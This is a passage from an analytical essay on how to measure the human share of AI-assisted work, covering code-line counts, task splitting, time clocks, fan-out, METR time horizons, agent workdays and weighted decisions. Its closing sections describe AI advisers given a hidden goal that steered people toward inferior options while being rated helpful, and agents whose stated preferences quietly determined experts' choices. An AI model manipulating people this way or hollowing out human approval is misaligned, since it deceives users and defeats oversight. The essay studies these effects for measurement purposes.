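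Comparisons between companies are harder still. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The survey's figure is lower even though it includes code that AI only assisted, probably because it covers an earlier period and people at many companies. Because of these differences, it can't be used to check Google's figure.

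Counting lines of code also inflates the share of whoever writes longer code. If an AI takes twenty lines for a function that a person would write in ten, and each writes half the functions, the AI's share of the lines is 67%.

A falling human share doesn't necessarily mean that people write less code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose a day's output was 100 lines in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it, and 800 lines in 2026. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the 800 lines, people wrote 160, more than before. Their output would have fallen only if Claude's share was above 87.5%. It may well have been, since Anthropic says "more than" 80% and one employee reported writing no code for about five months, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether people were writing more code or less.

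Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold rise "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The evaluation group METR addressed the separate question of how much faster the research has become in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### How AI can write most of the code while people steer most changes

According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety and security report on the model of that name, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

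This is compatible with Google's 75% because the two figures measure different things. Suppose there are 100 changes of 100 lines each. An AI makes 12 of them without any human steering or contribution, writing all 1,200 lines. People steer or contribute to the other 88, in which the AI writes about 72 of every 100 lines. Altogether the AI writes about 75% of the code, so the human share is about 25% by lines but 88% by changes.

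The gap can be wider. If engineers typed nothing and only told the AI what to fix, the human share would be zero by lines and could still be 88% by changes. (Google's 75% covers the whole company in April and the 88% covers Google DeepMind in October, so the example shows only that such figures can coexist.)

Anthropic's own figures are compatible in the same way. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May, and in August people still supervised or directed all the R&D work that the index measured.

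The share of changes is the better figure for judging whether the work could go on without people, because it includes the direction people give as well as the code they type. But it counts a one-sentence correction the same as a day of programming. The share of lines is more useful for planning code review, since reviewers have to read the lines no matter who asked for them.

### Splitting the tasks

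A count of tasks also depends on how finely somebody divides them. If an operation has ten steps and a person takes one, the human share is 10%. If an analyst then splits each of the nine AI steps into four, there are 36 AI steps and one human step, and the human share is

$$\frac{1}{1+36}\approx 2.7\%$$

Nobody has done anything differently. Software makes this kind of split likely because an agent's log may record every command, while a person's afternoon of thinking appears as one entry.

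Measuring work in labour hours solves this version of the problem. If each of the ten steps takes an hour, the 36 smaller steps take a quarter of an hour each, and the human share remains one hour in ten.

They don't solve it for shares based on grades, because splitting a task can change its grade. Suppose a 40-hour task graded "collaborates" is split into 30 hours of coding, which the AI leads, and 10 hours of choosing what to build, where it only assists. The share of work that the AI leads rises from zero to 75%, although the total hours are the same. Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. This rule is sensible for forecasting, but it separates the easy parts from the hard ones, so it tends to push grades towards the extremes.

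They also divided tasks that call for research taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. If all tasks have equal weight, this raises the human share for as long as people keep those tasks. Dividing them less finely would lower it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. If setting priorities were a single entry in a list of sixty equally weighted tasks, it would add less than 2 percentage points to the human share.

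At the other extreme, an evaluator can treat the whole project as one unit. The Remote Labor Index does this by measuring the share of remote-work projects an AI can fully automate. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best model automated 15.8%. This share can be low even when the AI is good at most of the steps. If a project has ten steps and the AI gets each one right 83% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 16% of projects without help.

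End-to-end research is even harder for AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain. These capability tests don't show how people divide real work with AI, but they suggest why a company can use AI in nearly every task and still need people to produce a finished result.

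### Work that would not have happened

AI also changes which tasks get done. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60% of their work, and that 27% of the Claude-assisted work was tasks nobody would otherwise have done. If all the tasks were the same size, about 16 in every 100 were extra. Without those, the share of tasks involving Claude falls from 60% to 52%.

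The effect is larger when a big batch of new work arrives at once. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut a class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. A team of ten that spends three months on its usual work without AI does 2.5 person-years of work. If those fixes are added to the team's total, weighted by labour hours, the human share drops from 100% to 38%, even though the ten people have worked exactly as before and probably nobody would have paid for four years of bug fixing.

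A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the fraction of work done by AIs "relatively useless" for measuring acceleration because it doesn't account for this change in what a company works on. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure how much faster research goes. The fraction is still useful to anyone who has to check all the new work, since 800 fixes need checking whether or not anyone would have made them by hand.

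A partial remedy comes from price statistics, which track the cost of a fixed basket of goods. A company could keep one year's task list, measure the human share of those tasks in later years, and report new kinds of work separately. The list would slowly go out of date, as the baskets do, so the company would have to replace it periodically and publish the human share under both the old and new lists for the year of the change.

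### Ceilings and averages

As AI's share of output approaches 100%, small increases in the share reflect large changes in the ratio of AI to human output. When AI writes 80% of the code, there are four lines of AI code for each human line. At 90% there are nine, and at 99% there are 99. The rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the AI code per human line by eleven, but on a chart of AI's share the line appears to level off.

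In Anthropic's index, the share at "collaborates" or higher has passed 90% and has little room to rise. The share at "leads" will be more informative for a while. If that also gets close to 100%, attention will move to "autonomous", which was still at zero in August. A company that publishes the share at every grade each time won't have to change its headline measure halfway through a trend.

An average can also hide a department in which people do almost none of the work. The AI share is 25% whether AI leads a quarter of the tasks in every department or all of the tasks in one of four equally sized departments. The second case is more worrying if, for example, that department tests new models for dangerous behaviour.

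AI-led work at Anthropic seems to be unevenly spread, judging by computing power. According to PyTorchKR, safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in one week of July 2026, but 12% of that for AI-led AI R&D. The AI-led share of safety research's computing power that week was therefore twice the average for all AI R&D.

Anthropic's 378 finest-grained categories contain about 40 sampled tasks each. If the rater model gives one grade to a whole category, that grade could also hide a few tasks that ran with no human involvement. The category would still count as "leads" or "collaborates" if people closely supervised the other tasks.

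Anthropic describes one project that came close to this. Its agents spent a total of 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Those 800 hours would barely change a company-wide average.

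## Measuring time and attention

A count of tasks shows what people did in an operation, but not how long they had to be there. Employers need to know that to plan staffing, and analysts need it to estimate how many attacks one crew can run. There are three ways to measure that time, and the human share depends heavily on the choice.

### Three clocks

Elapsed time runs from the start of the operation to its end. Human time is the number of minutes people spend on the operation. Human-equivalent time is the number of labour hours people would have needed to do it without AI.

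Suppose an archivist wants a box of old letters transcribed and indexed. Writing the instructions takes five minutes. An AI agent then works for two hours on a job that would have taken a person 20 hours. By elapsed time, the human share is

$$\frac{5}{5+120}=4\%$$

By human-equivalent labour it is

$$\frac{5}{5+1200}\approx 0.4\%$$

Both figures include the same five minutes of the archivist's time, but the second is about ten times smaller because the agent works ten times as fast as a person.

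Elapsed time is a poor basis for comparing one year with the next, because the human share rises when AI systems get faster, even if people do no extra work. If a new model finished the letters in one hour instead of two, the archivist's work would be unchanged, but the human share of elapsed time would rise to 7.7%. The human share of human-equivalent labour would stay at 0.4%.

Human minutes are the hardest of the three to measure. A log records when the archivist typed something, but not whether they spent the previous ten minutes reading the agent's output or taking a break.

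There may also be long periods when nobody is working. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The human share of such a session is at least 80% if waiting counts as human time, and at most 20% if it counts as AI time. Neither figure sensibly describes who did the work, so it is better to report waiting separately.

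### How many machines one person can run

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents to supervise. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed several measures for people who control robots. One was neglect tolerance, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Another was fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once.

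Jacob Crandall, working with Olsen and Goodrich, later tested ways of predicting fan-out from two times. If $N$ is the neglect tolerance and $I$ is the interaction time, meaning how long a person has to spend with the robot before leaving it again, then

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{I+N}{I}=1+\frac{N}{I}$$

A person who gives a robot one minute of attention and can then leave it for nine has time for nine other robots, so the fan-out is 10. The archivist gives the agent five minutes and leaves it for 120, so the archivist could handle 25 boxes of letters at once. That fan-out of 25 is the reciprocal of the 4% human share of elapsed time. Fan-out and the reciprocal of the human share match whenever the person leaves each machine alone for as long as is safe.

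In practice 25 is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the agents need help one at a time and that the archivist loses no time remembering which box is which. If two agents get stuck together, one of them has to wait. Mary Cummings and others who studied how one operator controls several drones added this waiting time to $I$ in the fraction $N/I$. If each agent waits ten minutes for attention, the archivist's fan-out falls from 25 to 9.

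In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. This figure reflects each user's weekly peak and doesn't measure how many agents they could have supervised well. Some of them may have left agents alone for too long, and many of the other users probably just didn't have three jobs to hand out.

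### How long people leave agents alone

The best public data on this come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use. For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and parts of the analysis use a sample of 500,000 of them. For other companies' products built on Claude, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent), which it can't reliably link into sessions. Claude did most of the classifying in both datasets.

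For Claude Code, the study measures turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

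Turn length is elapsed time, so it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a faster mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If all of a 45-minute turn sped up by that much, it would take 18 minutes, with the same work done and the same lack of supervision. Turn length also differs from neglect tolerance because it measures how long people actually left Claude alone, including any time Claude spent going in the wrong direction.

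The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability alone doesn't explain it. On this reading, users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and existing models could already have worked alone for longer than people let them. This reading seems plausible to me, but the user population was also changing. It doubled between January and mid-February, which may partly explain why the longest turns got shorter again.

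Anthropic also counted how often its own staff intervened. Between August and December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If sessions stayed the same length, the average stretch between interventions grew by about half. The study doesn't report how long interventions lasted, and one can be a single word or ten minutes of explanation, so the time people spent intervening per session may have fallen or risen.

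Experienced users manually approve Claude's actions less often and interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be doing harder tasks, which need more input anyway.

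This change makes attention harder to measure. Somebody who approves every action leaves a record each time, while somebody who watches for half an hour without needing to step in leaves none. A log would show the human share falling even if both people paid equally close attention.

Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). An agent that reliably asks for help is easier to run alongside others because nobody has to keep checking whether it is stuck. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

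In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, probably in part because approving every step gets impractical when a task has hundreds.

These figures are upper bounds because of the kind of mistake Claude made in classifying the calls. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. For example, a transcript may contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. If Claude made this mistake in a fifth of the calls that had no person involved, the true share $x$ would satisfy

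$$x+0.2\,(1-x)=0.73$$

which gives about 66%. (The one in five is invented.) The bound covers only this error. Later reviews that Anthropic can't see could make the true figure higher.

The 73% figure also doesn't mean that people did 73% of the work. A call counts in full whether the person guided the agent for an hour or glanced at it once, and an agent that edits a thousand files has a thousand chances to enter the sample.

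### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much agents can do alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. It therefore belongs to the human-equivalent clock, though people often mistake it for the agent's running time.

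METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it uses estimates. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times, and each attempt passes or fails. A March note by METR (2026) puts the collection at about 230 tasks in about 80 families. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/t_{50})^{b}}$$

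where $t$ is the human time for a task, $t_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=t_{50}$ the probability is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

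Anthropic's study compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile turn. The two numbers could describe roughly the same amount of work, because METR's estimate is based on how long tasks take people. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic says the numbers are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than they can handle. The smooth rise in turn length is better evidence that people do so.

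A long operation doesn't require an agent with a long time horizon either. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The archivist's 20 hours of letters might be 200 letters at six minutes each, which an agent with a one-hour horizon could probably manage.

METR warns that the measure is unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the last model on its update list is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026. As of October, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, corrected from about 14.5, and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. If that trend continued after Opus 4.6 came out in February, the best models would reach roughly 60 hours by early December, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the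 apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate. In July, METR (2026) introduced a different metric, the expenditure horizon, for an agent's ability on optimisation problems.

Results on real work are lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a few hours, even though the models were newer than Opus 4.6. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while a researcher's request usually depends on things the agent doesn't know. OpenAI also found at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, in the six months before September 2026.

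### Agent workdays

OpenAI also compares the running time of its agents with the working time of its staff. It adds up the hours of all the agents in its research organisation and converts them into eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, there were fewer agent workdays than human workdays. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. By November there were 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite a follow-up report by OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

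The human share of total hours fell from 24% to 15% in about three months. It could have fallen this much without the researchers working fewer hours.

Agent workdays include the hours of all agents running at the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, and notes that the total includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. The eight-hour conversion also raises the figure because agents can run day and night. One agent running continuously counts as three workdays a day, so 5.7 agent workdays per researcher is equivalent to fewer than two such agents.

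The amount of work done in an agent-hour also varies. In one hour, an agent may replace ten hours of human work, as with the letters, or it may keep retrying a command that fails. A model that does the same work in less time lowers the ratio.

AI use also varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the company's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest use had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

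A single project can change the ratio of agent to human workdays. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours. If they all ran throughout, that is about 110,000 agent workdays of eight hours. In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 researchers who each work 20 days a month, the project would add about 5.5 to that month's ratio.

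Pistillo and colleagues conclude that from now on any proportion between humans and AI will probably be inflated and unrepresentative of how much companies have handed over to AI. That is right for proportions based on running time, but not for every proportion. The number of human hours an operation needs doesn't change just because somebody starts more agents.

### From human hours to capacity

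Let $h$ be the human hours an operation still needs, divided by the hours it would need if people did everything. If the all-human operation takes $L$ hours, the version with AI takes $hL$ hours of human time. One hour of human work is then enough for $1/(hL)$ operations instead of $1/L$, so capacity grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1/(hL)}{1/L}=\frac{1}{h}$$

| AI share of the original hours | $h$ | Operations per human hour (all-human = 1) |
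|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100 |

Raising the AI share of the work from 80 to 90% doubles what the same people can do, and raising it from 90 to 99% multiplies it by ten. If the 80–90% that Anthropic reported for the espionage campaign were a share of hours, the crew could attack twice as many targets at 90% as at 80%.

Small errors in recorded time matter a lot when $h$ is small. The letters would have taken a person 20 hours and five minutes, so the archivist's five minutes give a capacity of 241. If the archivist also spent 25 unrecorded minutes checking the transcripts, the true figure is 40. The same 25 minutes would hardly matter in an operation where people still did half the work. Anyone reporting a very low human share should therefore check carefully for unrecorded time before converting it to a capacity.

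The formula also holds only if operations succeed as often with AI as without it. If they succeed half as often, the number of successful operations per human hour is half of $1/h$.

There is a close relative of this formula in computing. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation brings less and less benefit, because the other part still takes as long as before. In the usual statement of Amdahl's law, if a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

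$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If the AI does the fraction $p$ of the work and people do the rest, the human share is $h = 1-p$. An infinitely fast AI would give a speed-up of $1/h$, and a real one gives less. The archivist's agent is ten times as fast as a person, so the box of letters gets done 9.6 times as fast, compared with 241 times for an infinitely fast AI.

The archivist can still reach a capacity of 241 with this agent by working on other boxes in the meantime. The three clocks show how:

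$$\frac{1}{h}=\frac{\text{human-equivalent time}}{\text{elapsed time}}\times\frac{\text{elapsed time}}{\text{human time}}$$

The first fraction is the speed-up of one operation, 9.6, and the second is the fan-out, 25. Their product is 241. People who can't run operations side by side, perhaps because each one depends on the result of the previous one, get only the speed-up.

Pistillo and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to AI R&D. Once AI does most of the process, the steps people still do limit its overall speed, and automating each further step brings a greater speed-up than the one before. Cutting the human part from 50% to 45% of the original hours raises the maximum speed-up by 11%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles it. A company in a race therefore has the strongest reason to remove people when few human steps are left, and those may be the steps that somebody kept for safety.

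Human hours aren't the only limit on research. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, but it also says computing power may become a more important constraint. Some experiments take a week to run no matter who starts them. If such runs made up 30% of a project's original length and nobody could shorten them, the project could run at most about 3.3 times as fast, even with no people involved.

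## Weighing decisions and checking that approval is real

A researcher may take ten minutes to choose which week-long experiment to run. A measure based on time gives that choice very little weight, even though it determines what the computers do for the rest of the week. A measure that weights decisions by their consequences counts it for more.

### From a list of decisions to a share

The evaluator first lists every decision that a sensible person could have made differently. This excludes steps with only one workable option and includes decisions that people made without noticing, such as accepting a default. The evaluator then attributes each decision to a person or to the AI, gives it a weight, and divides the weight of the human decisions by the total weight.

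The weight should reflect how much harm a wrong choice could do, how hard it would be to undo, and whether the decision opens the next stage of the operation. One simple rule gives every decision one point, adds up to four for harm and up to three for irreversibility, and adds two if the decision opens the next stage. The maximum is ten. (These numbers are invented, and another scale might do as well.)

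Suppose a cheesemaker finds dangerous bacteria in a sample and uses an AI agent to help run a recall. The operation involves 20 decisions. People settle four of them: whether to recall the cheese, which batches to include, whether to warn the public and when to restart production. The agent settles the other 16, such as which courier to use and which shops to phone first. By count, the human share is 20%. If each of the four human decisions scores ten and each of the agent's scores one, it is

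$$\frac{4\times 10}{4\times 10+16\times 1}\approx 71\%$$

Nobody has to accept the ten. The share can be recalculated for other weights:

| Weight of a human decision (agent's = 1) | Human share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 83% |

If people make $k$ of $n$ decisions and the agent makes the rest, people's weighted share reaches half when each of their decisions counts $(n-k)/k$ times as much as one of the agent's. Here that ratio is four. This break-even weight is worth publishing with the percentage, because readers who doubt that the decision to recall matters ten times as much as the choice of courier may still agree that it matters more than four times as much.

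The agent's decisions need equally careful scoring. If the agent also worked out which shops had received the bad batches, a mistake could leave contaminated cheese on sale, so that decision should probably also score a ten. That one item, which an evaluator could easily have classed as clerical work, lowers the human share from 71% to 62%.

The people under assessment shouldn't set the weights alone. A company that wants to look in control has a reason to weight its authorisations heavily, and a supplier advertising its agent has a reason to weight them lightly. The people who would bear the consequences, or an outside reviewer, are better placed to set the weights. They should do it before the operation starts, because afterwards everyone knows which decision went wrong and will tend to overweight it. If several people score the list independently, the evaluator can report the median share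 along with the lowest and highest.

### Decisions in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attributes decisions, without weighting them, in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each to Claude or to the user. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

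To combine the two figures, let $q$ be the fraction of decisions that concern planning, and let each planning decision weigh $w$ times as much as an execution decision. Then

$$\text{human share}=\frac{0.7\,qw+0.2\,(1-q)}{qw+(1-q)}$$

If one decision in five concerns planning, the human share is 30% with equal weights and 56% with planning weighted ten times as heavily. However large $w$ is, the share can't go above 70%. (The calculation treats averages across sessions as if they came from one pool of decisions.)

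Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by Claude, and an expert's to about twelve. If each prompt counts as one human step, novices took 17% of the steps and experts took 8%. The experts' smaller share nevertheless went with better steering and better results. Novice sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

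Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons might make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, which addresses some alternative explanations but not this one. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

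### How much is at stake

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, measured the consequences of whole conversations instead of single decisions. They analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, sampled over two weeks in April and May 2026. They used a model to rate how reversible each task was, who outside would see the result and how serious an error could be, and then to place the task in one of four tiers. The tiers were ephemeral (20% of tasks), operational (24%), consequential (44%) and high-stakes (12%). About a third of conversations contained no actionable task, so the top two tiers, with 56% of tasks, seem to account for about 37% of all conversations.

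The researchers number the tiers from 0 to 3 and average them by subject. Legal and financial guidance averages 2.14 and academic coursework 1.06. These averages are a reasonable way to rank subjects, but the tier numbers would make poor decision weights. Ephemeral decisions would have zero weight, and a high-stakes decision, which may be irreversible, would have only three times the weight of an operational one. An evaluator could use the same tiers but would need to choose different weights, perhaps 1, 3, 10 and 30.

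People led the work in 72% of the conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%. People are likely to lead in a chat service, where hardly anything happens until someone types, and the sample excludes Anthropic's agent products. More encouragingly, people seemed to take more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and people used the output unchanged in 21% of the ephemeral conversations and 13% of the high-stakes ones.

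The researchers checked the labels only lightly. For each attribute, they compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations, found 56% agreement at first, and revised the instructions until all ten matched. Ten correct labels out of ten on new conversations would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%, and this result is weaker evidence because the researchers used the same ten conversations to revise the instructions.

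### Counting the gates

A simpler measure avoids weights altogether. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose one for AI agents that do chemistry, which divides the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions:

$$R_H=\frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

Someone still has to identify which decisions are consequential, but that is easier than rating how consequential each one is. An evaluator can often calculate the ratio from a system's design before anyone runs an experiment. The ratio counts only mandatory gates, so a supervisor who watches the laboratory, ready to stop it, does not raise the ratio. Li and colleagues treat autonomy similarly, in that a compulsory approval before routine physical work lowers a system's autonomy level, while having monitoring and emergency stops does not necessarily lower it.

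A weakness of the ratio is that it can rise without people controlling anything more. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves each of a laboratory agent's experimental campaigns once, and that approval covers the objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The agent can then submit samples, analyse the results, repeat failed measurements and close the campaign. If it makes 24 consequential choices along the way, the gate ratio is 1 in 25, or 4%. If the laboratory split the same approval into five, the ratio would be 5 in 29, or 17%.

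The 4% figure also understates the effect of the single approval, because the agent can't go beyond the approved samples or budget. The ratio is informative only with a list of the decisions made at each gate and what the agent can't do afterwards.

More approval gates aren't always better either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. That is sensible if independent checks of the agent's work demonstrate the reliability. A long run of approvals is much weaker evidence, because the reviewers may have stopped looking.

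### Whether an approval is a decision

Suppose two of the cheesemaker's four decisions were approvals. The agent proposed which batches to recall and when to restart production, and a manager clicked "yes" to both. If the manager considered the proposals and could have refused, the human share is still 71%. If the manager clicked without reading, the agent made those decisions and the share is 36%. People debating meaningful human control of weapons face the same question of whether a human's approval is a real decision.

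In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. Pistillo and colleagues cite them for the general rule that when an agent, human or artificial, prepares the options, the people reviewing them tend to approve what it proposes.

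*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four conditions a person must meet to have effective control at a gate, taken from a 2024 framework for human oversight. The person needs the power to stop or change the action, adequate knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to do the job and the intention to do it. A manager who can't delay the restart fails the first condition, and one who sees only a two-line summary fails the second. The framework is useful as a checklist, but nobody has validated it as a universal test. The paper also reports that in 2022 Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally can't perform the functions these policies give them.

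One reason is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion even when other evidence points the other way. Skill doesn't reliably protect against it. In a study of 50 professional mammography readers described in The Transmitter, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Perhaps when the software didn't flag a faint lesion, they felt reassured and didn't look again.

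Data scientists' expertise seems to have helped them more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less. With only 20 people, the study is better evidence that this trade-off exists than of how large it is.

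### A coin flip that settled most of the analysis

These studies concern mistakes, but many important decisions have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

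Fifty specialists in causal inference (the use of data to work out what causes what) were given an AI coding agent and a set of observational data, and asked for a policy recommendation. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants chose it 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

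The 86% includes people who would have chosen the same option anyway. About 86% of people choose option A when the agent favours A, and about 14% choose A when it favours B. The researchers report the difference, 72 percentage points, as the agent's effect. Unless some people chose an option *because* the agent argued against it, about 72% of these choices were determined by the coin flip. The human share could be 100% if each choice is logged under the person who confirmed it, but it would be nearer 28% if measured by influence.

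The coin flip had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation to extend or end the programme under study, an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Influence over the intermediate choices seems to have affected the final recommendation, as one would expect when each choice limits the next.

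Participants' own accounts gave little sign of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Self-reports are therefore a poor test of whether people exercised their own judgement.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Participants who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

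The trial has clear limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent may not do as consistently. But ordinary agents aren't neutral. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many people who use the same model may reach the same "independent" judgement.

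Going along with the agent wasn't a mistake in this trial, since both options were defensible. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which it was a mistake. Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about financial or emotional decisions. Two of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people preferred such an option by roughly five to eight times. Most people still called these advisers helpful, including 87% of those who consulted the simpler one about money.

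### Seconds and refusals

Organisations can check approvals more easily by looking at how long they take. At about 240 words a minute, a 600-word proposal takes two and a half minutes to read, so someone who approves it after ten seconds hasn't read it all. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 software-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the timing is right, the doctors signed the rejections without reviewing the claims, but a count of decisions would still have included all 300,000 as theirs.

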